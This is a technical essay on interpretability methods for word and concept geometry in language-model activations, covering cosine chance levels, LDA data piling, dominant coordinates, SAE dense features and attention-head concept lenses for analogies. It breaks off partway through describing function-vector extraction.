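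Gemma 2B has about 125 tokens per dimension, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues point out that the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 here. Invented hierarchies should therefore satisfy the relations with errors of about this size.

Trained vectors aren't random, so this leaves a gap, but the algebra of whitening partly fills it. If the whitened vectors all have the same length, their average squared cosine over all pairs is

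(k − n) / (n(k − 1))

which is very close to 1/n when k is much larger than n. A whitened vocabulary is therefore as close to perpendicular on average as a random one, regardless of what the words mean. However, this average covers about 33 billion pairs. Dog and cat could still have a cosine of 0.3, so whitening does not make every finding about related words trivial.

Near-perpendicular concept vectors also can't explain both relations. If the vectors for animal, mammal and bird were all perpendicular, the sibling relation would hold automatically, but the parent relation would fail because ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal contains −ℓ_animal. With vectors of equal length, the cosine between this difference and ℓ_animal would be −0.71. The invented bleggs pass only because the lant is also one of the words in the blegg average.

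### Park's answer

Kiho Park replied to the first post, agreeing that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointing to a revised version with more. Park also noted that the critics never estimated a vector for joy in their plot of joy and sadness. When both vectors are estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine is 0.22, about ten times the chance standard deviation, so they are neither perpendicular nor opposed. A positive cosine is reasonable for opposites that share most of their content, like happy and sad among Gemma's SAE features.

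The revised paper by Park and colleagues tests the parent relation in three ways:

| Vectors compared | Words used to estimate them | Cosine between parent and child − parent |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with true parents | all, or a separate 70% for each category | close to 0 |
| Real, with random parents | all, or a separate 70% | far from 0 |
| Shuffled among words | all | close to 0 |
| Shuffled among words | a separate 70% for each category | about −0.2 |

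The result for random parents is what the calculation for perpendicular vectors predicts, so high dimensions alone don't produce the parent relation. Shuffled vectors with all the words do produce it, because each child's words are also in its parent's list. Park and colleagues explain this in an appendix. Suppose a child has N_a words, its parent has those and N_b more, and all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d. If each category's vector is the average of its words, then

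ℓ_child · ℓ_parent = ℓ_parent · ℓ_parent = d / (N_a + N_b)

and the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent. The child could be "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent could add "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

Drawing a separate 70% sample for each category breaks this inclusion, because only about 70% of the child's sampled words are in the parent's sample. The product on the left therefore falls to 0.7 times the product in the middle. If the child has half the parent's words, the expected cosine is −0.24, close to what the researchers found for shuffled vectors. Real vectors are less affected because words in the same category resemble one another, so a 70% sample has nearly the same average as the full list.

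That resemblance is real, but it is much less than a special geometry for hierarchies. A parent's average is always a weighted average of its children's averages. If child i has a share pᵢ of the parent's words and an average mᵢ, and the parent's average is m, then

Σᵢ pᵢ (mᵢ − m) · m = 0

for any vectors at all. The right angle between parent and refinement is thus guaranteed on average, and only the spread around it is informative. Park and colleagues use an LDA estimator, but describe its results as similar to averages. A stricter control would be a false parent that joins two real categories, such as mammals and furniture. If the two categories have the same number of words and their average vectors are equally long, this false parent passes exactly.

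Nava and Wyart's vectors, built from co-occurrence alone, also pass the test with separate 70% samples. But Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, applied the same estimator to activations from texts about mathematical structures such as groups and rings, and found that the orthogonality did not hold.

The critics are right about the polytopes and about the plots of the words used in fitting. In their abstract, they also call the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", which is too strong for the held-out words. The results for those words show that Gemma's vectors group by category, but don't establish that the model has a special way of encoding hierarchy.

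### What counts as a high cosine

The chance level for a cosine depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For two vectors pointing in random directions, the figures are

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Pairs beyond 0.71 in absolute value | Range containing 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | −0.997 to 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 29% | −0.95 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.5% | −0.60 to 0.60 |
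| 2,304 | 0.021 | practically none | −0.04 to 0.04 |

A cosine of 0.3 between two offsets is about 14 standard deviations above chance in Gemma 2 2B's full activation space, but less than one after projection to ten dimensions. In a two-dimensional plot, a quarter of random pairs have a cosine above 0.71, so four words that look like a trapezoid are easy to find. Comparing cosines from before and after a projection therefore requires a separate chance level for each.

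These figures assume that all directions are equally likely, which is a poor assumption for unwhitened activations. If half the variance lay along a single direction and the rest were spread over thousands, the typical size of a chance cosine would be about 0.34 instead of 0.02.

### How LDA separates random labels

LDA can overfit in the same way as the average of 100 nonsense words. Suppose we have 1,000 mutually perpendicular offsets of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, and we label each one "capital" or "plural" at random. Let w be the sum of the offsets labelled "capital". Then w · r is exactly 1 for every offset r with that label and 0 for every other. Projecting onto w therefore collapses each group to a single point, and the same method would work for any other assignment of labels.

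The offsets don't have to be perpendicular. Finding a direction w that sends each offset to a chosen value means solving one equation per offset,

w · rᵢ = tᵢ

with one unknown per dimension. If there are no more offsets than dimensions and none is a combination of the others, there is a solution for any targets tᵢ. Setting the same target for all offsets with the same label makes the within-class scatter zero, and the ratio that LDA maximises becomes infinite. With several relations, each can have its own target point.

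Statisticians call this data piling. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017), two classes can collapse completely once the number of dimensions is at least the number of points minus one. For Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 2,305 offsets, and ten relations with 197 pairs each would provide only 1,970. New data generally don't pile up along the direction found this way, according to *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022). In the perpendicular example, a new offset perpendicular to the others would land at 0 whatever its relation.

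More pairs reduce the problem only gradually. For two classes, LDA finds the same direction as a linear regression that predicts the label. With N offsets, n dimensions and random labels, the regression explains on average a fraction n/(N − 1) of the variation in the labels. It still explains half the variation with 4,608 offsets, twice the number of dimensions, and 10% with about 23,000.

Li and colleagues' clusters were not this extreme. Complete piling would give a silhouette score of 1 on the training pairs, but their plots stop at 0.5. They may have had more pairs than dimensions, added a ridge term, or used software that drops directions with no within-class scatter. Any of these would prevent complete piling but could leave substantial overfitting. A transformation built without relation labels can't overfit to them in this way.

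### Controls

Four controls would help to distinguish a relation in the model from a by-product of the method:

| Control | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled relation labels | Clusters that LDA could make from any grouping | A distractor that differs between relations |
| Random vectors with matched covariance | Agreement caused by the overall shape of the data | Any real grouping of the words, including by length |
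| Held-out word pairs | Directions that fit only the training pairs | A distractor shared by old and new pairs |
| Held-out relations | Directions specific to the relations used in fitting | A distractor common to all the relations |

To test against shuffled labels, researchers should keep the offsets, reassign the relation names at random, and refit LDA after each shuffle, because shuffling only after the fit would miss the overfitting. If true labels give a silhouette score of 0.5 and shuffled ones give 0.45, LDA's flexibility accounts for nearly all of the clustering. An analysis of parallelograms also needs a separate test, which Fournier and colleagues ran on word2vec, that shuffles capitals among countries to check whether each country is matched with its own capital.

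Vectors with matched covariance are sampled at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. They show how much agreement to expect when a few directions contain most of the variance. Park and colleagues' shuffling is stricter because it keeps every real vector and changes only which word each belongs to.

Testing on held-out pairs is the most direct check on data piling, but a direction that passes may still be unrelated to the relation's meaning. A direction that measures word length, for example, can also help sort new pairs. Comparison with simpler data can expose some of these shortcuts. Gangloff took 21 pairs of mathematical structures whose definitions differ by one requirement, such as having inverses, and compared the offsets between their activation vectors. Pairs that added the same requirement had an average cosine of 0.03 to 0.06, against 0.005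 to 0.014 for different requirements. The difference is detectable, but vectors built only from word counts in the same texts gave 0.17 for the same requirement, so the small agreement in the activations is weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

Another of Gangloff's experiments shows why it can help to hold out more than individual examples. Gangloff trained a linear classifier on the activations of two DeepSeek models to judge whether statements such as "ℤ is an abelian group" were true, then tested it on structures absent from the training data, using false statements that were nearly right. The classifier ranked true statements above false ones about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger. A classifier trained on word counts scored 58% when one object was held out but only 20% when a whole structure was, below the 50% expected from guessing. For word pairs,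 the equivalent would be to learn the distractor directions without country-to-capital pairs, then test them on those pairs.

These controls guard against false discoveries. To check whether a null result, such as the one from the search among Gemma's decoder vectors, missed a real structure, researchers need to plant a known structure and see whether the method finds it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) describes such a check for a different geometric measure, with 252,000 runs on synthetic vectors whose structure the researchers had set. For the SAE search, one could add 200 artificial pairs with a shared offset to the dictionary and vary how closely their offsets agree. If K-means missed them even at a cosine of 0.9, one could conclude very little about Gemma from its failure to find countries and capitals.

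## A few coordinates that dominate similarity scores

LDA can overfit because it uses relation labels to choose its directions. Several simpler clean-up methods use no relation labels. One reason to apply them is that in some transformers, a single coordinate out of hundreds determines nearly all of the cosine similarity between activations.

### Each coordinate's share of the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four transformers of the time, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The cosine between two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it splits exactly into contributions. Coordinate i contributes

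uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and divided it by the average cosine. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate had a share of 99.6%.

A coordinate can contribute a large share of the cosine similarity without determining which pairs are more similar than others. If it has the same value on every token, it raises all the cosines, and the differences between them come from the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top one, three or five coordinates and recomputed the cosines for the same pairs. They report r², the squared correlation between the old and new cosines, which is near 1 if the remaining coordinates determined which pairs were more similar and near 0 if the removed ones did.

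| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
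| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate accounts for three quarters of the average cosine similarity, but the other 767 still explain 82% of the variation in similarity. When two more coordinates are removed, the remaining 765 explain 23%.

With five coordinates removed, r² is 0.988 for word2vec and 0.930 for GloVe. The published transformer figures for three and five coordinates are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four models. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the five-coordinate figures are probably a mistake.

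In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averages 180, while the others have a standard deviation of 0.77. If the dominant coordinate were 180 on every token, the average cosine similarity would be about 0.99. The measured average is 0.88, so the coordinate must vary considerably between tokens.

Some of this variation depends on position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens that each come first in their input have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. This is a problem for analogy experiments that feed the model one word at a time without a start marker, because every single-token word is then in first position.

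These coordinates matter much less to the models' predictions than to cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in the last four layers and measured the change over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little, but often more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate did.

### Agreement with human judgements

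Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dominant coordinates obscured information about meaning, using 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the models' similarity scores with the ratings.

Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. The last layers had seemed to lose word meaning, but after standardising, their cosines matched the ratings about as well as those from the middle layers.

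Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary too much. Subtracting the mean and then removing the top seven principal components was generally effective, but similarity scores from the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 agreed poorly with human judgments. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa. For GPT-2's last layer, removing components did not help significantly, however many were removed.

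### What cancels in an offset

Suppose two unrelated words have the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, but without the first coordinate it is 0. Even (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), which are opposites apart from the first coordinate, have a cosine of about 0.98.

Now give four words a shared coordinate, followed by one for being a capital and one for the country:

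- Austria = (10, 0, 1)
- Vienna = (10, 1, 1)
- Switzerland = (10, 0, 2)
- Bern = (10, 1, 2)

Both country-to-capital offsets are (0, 1, 0), so the shared value cancels and the parallelogram is exact. If the first coordinate instead takes the values 10, 13, 12 and 8, the offsets become (3, 1, 0) and (−4, 1, 0), and the cosine between them falls to −0.84. If a coordinate varies independently from word to word with standard deviation s, subtraction increases its standard deviation to about 1.41s in the offsets.

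High cosines between individual words therefore don't reliably show whether a coordinate will disrupt analogies. That depends on how much the coordinate differs between the two words of each pair, and on whether that difference varies from pair to pair. If the coordinate rose by 3 in every pair, the offsets would look more alike, just as they would with a consistent change in word length.

### Three removals that need no relation labels

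The standard methods have different effects on the four words with the varying coordinate:

| Removal | Cosine between the offsets | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.84 | |
| Subtract the mean | −0.84 | What all the words in the sample have in common |
| Standardise | 0.10 | The original lengths and angles |
| Drop the first principal component | 0.73 | Anything else that varies along that direction |

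Subtracting the mean μ from every vector doesn't change the offsets, because (b − μ) − (a − μ) = b − a. It doesn't change Euclidean distances either, so it can affect a nearest-neighbour test only if the test ranks candidates by cosine. But if the sample contains only animals, subtracting the mean removes most of the information that they are animals, which matters when comparing the word vectors themselves rather than their offsets.

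Like whitening, standardising preserves exact parallelograms, but approximate ones can get better or worse. It shrinks coordinates that vary a lot and enlarges those that barely vary, including any that contain only noise. It also works only if the dominant direction lies along a few coordinates. A direction spread evenly over all 768 would give each coordinate about the same extra variance, so standardising would leave it as dominant as before.

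Principal components can find a dominant direction even when it doesn't line up with a single coordinate. Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed in *All-but-the-Top* to subtract the mean from word embeddings and then remove the top principal components, about one per hundred dimensions, which would be 23 for Gemma 2 2B. On word embeddings, this raised analogy accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points for semantic questions and 0.2 for grammatical ones. They suggest that the gain is small because subtracting one word vector from another in an analogy already cancels part of the dominant components.

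The top two components largely encoded how common a word is. Dropping them would therefore ruin a study of word frequency, and may remove meaning too. In Korchinski and colleagues' theory of word embeddings, the leading directions correspond to the strongest attributes. If royalty is stronger than gender, dropping the first component puts king and man at the same point. The offsets woman − man and queen − king remain equal, but a nearest-neighbour test can no longer distinguish queen from woman.

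### Newer models

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 text encoders and found that the right similarity metric depends on the model. Nine of the encoders, including Qwen2.5-7B, were "crowded", meaning that a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

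Parupudi measured how well cosines between sentences matched labels for similarity, paraphrase and entailment. Removing the top ten principal components raised the average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 on the crowded encoders. Removing ten random directions barely changed the results, so the gain comes from removing the top components specifically. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top components lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those components carried useful information. It would be sensible to check the share of variance in the largest coordinate, which is quick to compute, before removing anything from Gemma.

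In current models, extreme values are often confined to a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these "massive activations" through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few coordinates of the residual stream, later blocks carry them along almost unchanged, and blocks near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 adds the values and block 62 cancels them. The affected tokens have nearly constant activations, which act like extra parameters of the model. If only one word of a pair were on such a token, the extreme values would dominate the offset between the two words.

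These spikes aren't essential to language modelling, since changing the normalisation can suppress them without making the model worse. But they are hard to remove in other ways. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for their answer and rebuilt the spike on the start token inside that channel.

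### How SAEs represent shared and varying directions

An SAE's bias can represent a constant value without using any features. If it doesn't, some features have to be active on every token to supply that value.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how this happens. Before training, when the biases are zero, the encoder computes for feature i

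wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Here wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector and μ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds 10, so the feature is active on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it is never active.

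The bias can learn the mean during training, but features learn it faster, which leaves little error to move the bias towards it. Initialising the bias to the centre of the activations avoids this. If a few directions hold nearly all the variance, the activations also need whitening.

Protein and vision models were the worst cases. With the same SAE settings, 72% of features were dead (never active) on AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor, while almost none were dead on GPT-2. Subtracting the mean changed little for GPT-2, so a constant offset is unlikely to explain most of the features that are active on a large share of tokens in language models.

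Directions that vary on most tokens are a better explanation. This is the argument of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the 2025 paper in which Sun and colleagues traced dense features back to Gemma's activations. They also sorted the features they could explain into classes:

| Class | What the features track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, input throughout |
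| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic of the text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Late layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Principal component | Most of the first principal component | Various layers |

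The nullspace class provides some of the best evidence that the model uses these directions, even though they can be irrelevant to an analogy. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along one such direction at layer 25, the uncertainty of Gemma's predictions changed much more than when they did the same with random features. The effect shrank when they froze the scaling factor in the normalisation step, which suggests that Gemma uses the direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation.

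Removing principal components is not a substitute for removing dense features. One pair of opposite dense features matched the first component with a cosine above 0.75, but the other dense features lay mostly outside the first five components. For analogies, it would be simpler to put both words at the same position in the same sentence, so that most of the position information cancels.

"Features, not bugs" is a fair description of the dense subspace, but less so of the individual features in it. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different features within it. This supports a commenter's objection to *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which proposed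 a training penalty against dense features. If these features are axes of a subspace that the model uses, splitting them into rarer features could make the SAE easier to interpret but less faithful to the model.

### Centring within clusters

Subtracting one overall mean doesn't help if activations form several clusters with different means. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Concept Search* while using geometry to predict a model's errors. They hypothesize that a model combines two concepts poorly when their directions overlap.

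They tested it on two-step questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. For each question, they computed the absolute cosine similarity between Llama-3.2-3B's activations for the two separate steps, which in this example are the author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell. They used only questions for which the model got both steps right, but it failed on 78.4% of the combined questions.

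The activations clustered by the type of prompt, the family of tasks and other context, so the raw cosines mostly reflected which clusters the two steps came from. Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by eye from plots and subtracted each cluster's mean from its members. This reversed the result:

| Activations | Correlation between overlap and correct answers | Score for finding failures |
|---|---|---|
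| Raw | +0.178 | 0.778 |
| Centred within clusters | −0.210 | 0.873 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would get 0.784, so the raw cosines were slightly worse than chance.

The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose accuracy falls from 20% to 10% in one group as overlap rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and from 40% to 30% in another as overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Accuracy falls with overlap within each group, but it rises with overlap in the pooled data because the group with more overlap is more accurate. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of pattern when they examined pairs of clusters separately.

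A correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether answers are correct, so it is more useful for choosing which questions to test than for predicting any single answer. Choosing clusters by eye also lets researchers pick the grouping that works best. Centring within random groups of the same sizes would be a good control. The experiment used activations rather than SAE features and didn't look for parallelograms.

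For analogies, centring within clusters can do serious harm. If both words of a pair are in the same cluster, its mean cancels and the offset stays the same. If they are in clusters with means μ_A and μ_B, the offset becomes

(b − a) − (μ_B − μ_A)

If one cluster contains the countries and the other their capitals, the difference between the cluster means is the average country-to-capital offset, so the method subtracts the relation itself. In the example with a constant shared coordinate, both offsets would become zero. Clusters for an analogy experiment should therefore be based on the prompt, not on the kind of word.

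## Attention heads that carry meaning, spelling and relations

Directions can also be chosen using the model's own weights, rather than relation labels, as in LDA, or variance alone, as in principal component analysis. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed the activations of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, using weights from attention heads that copy words. The transformed activations gave correct answers to analogies such as "Greece is to Athens as China is to Beijing" far more often than the raw activations did.

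### Copying tokens and copying words

An attention block contains many parallel heads, each gathering its own information from the text so far. Llama-2-7b has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Some specialise in copying. If a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" later appears again, a token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes it more likely as the next token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind, concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the whole word's meaning.

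To find both kinds, the researchers measured what each head contributes when the model is about to repeat something. Their prompts contain the same string of random tokens twice, with a multi-token name after the first occurrence. At the end of the second occurrence, the model should predict the name again. The researchers recorded one head's output at this point and inserted it into another prompt, whose first half gave the model nothing to copy. If this raised the probability of the name's second token, one position later, the head was probably carrying the whole name. To score token heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first of those tokens.

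Any single head has little effect. The highest-scoring concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by only 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much as the runner-up. Switching off many heads together gives clearer evidence. Without its top concept heads, the model became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without its top token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 token heads switched off, it paraphrased a sentence it was prompted to repeat. The division was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, where switching off token heads also damaged translation.

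Concept heads also appear to carry meaning separately from language. The researchers took the heads' outputs while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". This worked best with about 80 heads, the number the analogy experiments later used.

### From heads to a transformation

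A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends. Its value matrix V and output matrix O determine what it reads there and what it adds to the residual stream. If h_s is the activation at position s, and α_s is the share of the head's attention that goes to that position, the head adds

Σ_s α_s O V h_s

In Llama-2-7b, V reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to 128, and O expands those back to 4,096. Anything along directions that V maps to zero has no effect on the output. If all the attention goes to one word, the head adds OVh, where h is that word's activation, so OV acts as a filter on h.

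Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the 80 top concept heads:

L = Σ_(heads) O V

They call L the concept lens and multiply every activation by it before doing any arithmetic. The same sum over the top 80 token heads gives a token lens. Because L is linear, it preserves exact parallelograms. It also removes any distractor that the heads don't read.

The lens can help even if it only shrinks a distracting coordinate. In the earlier three-country example, the coordinates were capital, country and letters. Suppose L keeps the first two and divides the third by ten. Vienna − Austria + Switzerland, which was (1, 2, 10), becomes (1, 2, 1). Bern is now at (1, 2, 0.4), which is 0.6 away, while Switzerland, previously the nearest word, is 1.0 away. The correct answer is therefore the nearest word even when the words in the question are allowed as answers.

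The sum is a simplification, because the heads sit in different layers and don't all read the same activation. Feucht and colleagues justify it by noting that the same shortcut had worked for function vectors, and that middle-layer activations may be fairly interchangeable.

### Analogies in Llama-2-7b

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model each word after a fixed prefix, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals.
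2. Take the activation of the word's last token at one layer.
3. Multiply it by the lens.
4. Compute Athens − Greece + China and find the nearest of all the words in that task, including the three in the question.

The prefix helps the model interpret ambiguous words. Without it, accuracy was slightly higher on common capitals but much lower on currencies, perhaps because "real" alone isn't clearly a currency. Using the last token suits words made of several tokens, because the model gathers information about the whole word there.

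Feucht and colleagues compared the concept lens with raw activations, the token lens and a lens built from all 1,024 heads. The concept lens was 80% accurate, against 47% for raw activations. These results are apparently for capitals, since they report around 50% for raw activations on capitals in their project page.

| Relation | Example | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Greece, Athens | Concept heads, as accurate as prompting the model with five examples |
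| Family members by gender | uncle, aunt | Concept heads |
| Verb and -ing form | code, coding | Token heads, about 80% against about 30% raw |
| Singular and plural noun | cow, cows | Concept and token heads both worked |
| Verb and -s form | search, searches | Token heads |
| Adjective and adverb, comparative or superlative | big, bigger | No gain from selecting heads instead of using all of them |

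Closeness between words can't explain the result for capitals. The question's words are among the candidate answers, so a method that ignored the offset would return China every time. Separating countries and capitals into two groups isn't enough either, because the point reached by adding the offset to China has to be closer to Beijing than to every other capital. The concept lens therefore preserves the identity of each country, which LDA on offsets isn't designed to do.

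Overfitting is less of a concern than with label-based methods, because no analogy pair influenced the choice of heads. The analogies affected only the choice of prefix and layer, which could help the raw activations too. The token lens is a useful control because it has the same number of heads and did worse on capitals. Repeating the test with 80 random heads would show how much of the gain comes from using any small group of heads.

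The 80% is not comparable with word2vec's 21% on the Google set with the input words allowed, because the list of common capitals has 23 pairs and so gives only 46 candidates, while word2vec searched a huge vocabulary. When the method got a participle wrong, it still often returned one of the words in the question, the same failure that Liu and colleagues describe for word embeddings. Feucht and colleagues published code for Llama-2-7b only, so it is unknown how well the method transfers to Gemma.

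The word "subspaces" in the paper's title needs some qualification. Each head's OV matrix has a rank of at most 128, but the concept lens combines 80 of them and covers all 4,096 dimensions. As Feucht (2026) acknowledges in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, the lens therefore stretches and shrinks directions instead of projecting onto a strict subspace.

Feucht and colleagues tested how many dimensions matter by keeping only the directions that the lens amplifies most and setting the rest to zero. Accuracy stayed about the same with as few as 256 directions, a sixteenth of the total. So the information needed for these analogies fits into a fairly small subspace, and the remaining directions do little harm. The published code runs this test at the layer where raw activations did best, which may not be the best layer for the lens.

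Like LDA, the lens changes distances, so a parallelogram that appears after applying it may not exist in the raw activations. The justification for LDA was that a later layer could, in principle, apply a similar transformation. That justification is stronger for the lens, because the model actually applies the 80 matrices to activations.

The recipe would also suit the search among Gemma's SAE features, because it needs no relation labels. A researcher could find Gemma's concept heads, build a lens from them, and multiply the decoder vectors by that lens before comparing the differences between them.

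### What counts as a distractor

Feucht pictures word activations as having a plane for meaning and an extra axis for the first letter. Greece, Athens, China and Beijing form a parallelogram on the plane. If the letter axis runs from 1 for A to 26 for Z, the step from Greece to Athens goes down by 6 and the step from China to Beijing goes down by 1. The letter axis makes the two offsets differ, even though first letters are irrelevant to the relation between a country and its capital.

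The pairs "coding"/"code" and "dancing"/"dance" are parallel mainly in spelling. Both pairs replace "-ing" with "-e", but the change in meaning is less regular, because "code" is usually a thing and "dance" is often an action. A transformation that removed spelling would therefore remove much of what the two pairs have in common.

Li and colleagues define distractors as features unrelated to the semantics of the text, and describe them as global. By that definition, spelling would always be a distractor. The Llama results are evidence against removing the same list of directions for every relation, because capitals and participles improved under different transformations of the same kind of activation. It is therefore safer to call a direction a distractor only for a particular relation.

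The results differed even between the two kinds of plural. Both lenses worked for nouns such as "cows", which differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Only the token lens worked for verbs such as "searches", where the -s mostly marks agreement with the subject.

Among word2vec's relations, grammatical ones such as student and students had the offsets that best matched each word with its own partner. Removing spelling from SAE decoder vectors before searching for parallelograms could therefore hide the ones most likely to be there.

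### Relations that cannot form parallelograms

Some relations can't be a fixed offset under any linear transformation that keeps their words apart. The argument that ruled out a shared offset for antonyms extends to any cycle. If applying a relation n times leads back to the starting word, the offset v would have to satisfy

n v = 0

so v is zero. Days of the week, for example, are a cycle of seven.

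For opposites, even the looser nearest-neighbour test fails if the two pairs are the same words in reverse order. Take "big is to small as small is to big". The landing point is

small − big + small = 2 small − big

The point 2·small − big is ‖small − big‖ away from small and twice as far from big, the correct answer. So big can't be the nearest candidate while small is also a candidate, whatever lens is used.

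Feucht and colleagues say they did not expect high accuracy on opposites because of the cyclic argument. That argument applies less well to their word2vec list, where every pair goes from a plain word to its negation, such as "likely" to "unlikely". A shared offset for negation could fit all these pairs, so a low score on the list would need another explanation. Part of the explanation might be that the prefix varies, as in "unlikely", "impossible" and "dishonest".

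Many-to-one relations, such as Chicago and Springfield both being in Illinois, can't have equal offsets, but they can still pass a nearest-neighbour test. For "remember is to R as ring is to R", the predicted point is R − remember + ring. This point is ‖ring − remember‖ from R and ‖R − remember‖ from ring, so R can be the nearest neighbour only if "remember" is closer to "ring" than to R.

A lens can bring words with the same first letter closer together by shrinking the other differences between them. This may explain why the token lens was much more accurate than raw activations at identifying first letters, even though Feucht and colleagues list a first-letter task among those that don't work well. Shrinking those differences also makes "remember" and "ring" harder to tell apart, so such a lens would be useless for recovering a word from its first letter.

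If two synonyms had exactly the same meaning and the lens removed everything else, the offset between them would be zero, so the landing point would be the third word of the question. A test that keeps the question's words in the pool of possible answers would count that as an error.

### Does the model add offsets?

High accuracy on capital analogies shows that the offsets between countries and their capitals are similar in the coordinates that attention heads write to, but it doesn't show that the model ever adds an offset such as Athens − Greece to another vector.

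*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, provides more direct evidence. They studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, using prompts that contained worked examples. For several tasks, including naming a country's capital, uppercasing a word and forming the past tense, they found that a key part of the mechanism was a simple vector addition, usually performed by feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Medium, adding such a vector to the activation for Poland makes the model output Warsaw.

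Feucht and colleagues speculate that these may be the same vectors as Athens − Greece in the coordinates of the concept heads. This is consistent with the timing of the additions, which occur in middle to late layers, after concept heads have moved the word's meaning into place. But the two studies used different models, so confirming the idea would require finding matching vectors within one model.

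### How researchers extract a function vector

Li and colleagues don't report adding their offsets to Gemma's activations to see whether the output changes. That kind of test is how *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* finds and evaluates its function vectors, which, unlike those offsets, come from attention heads. For a relation such as country to capital, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on prompts containing several example pairs and a final country, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
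2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the relation.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct capital rises.
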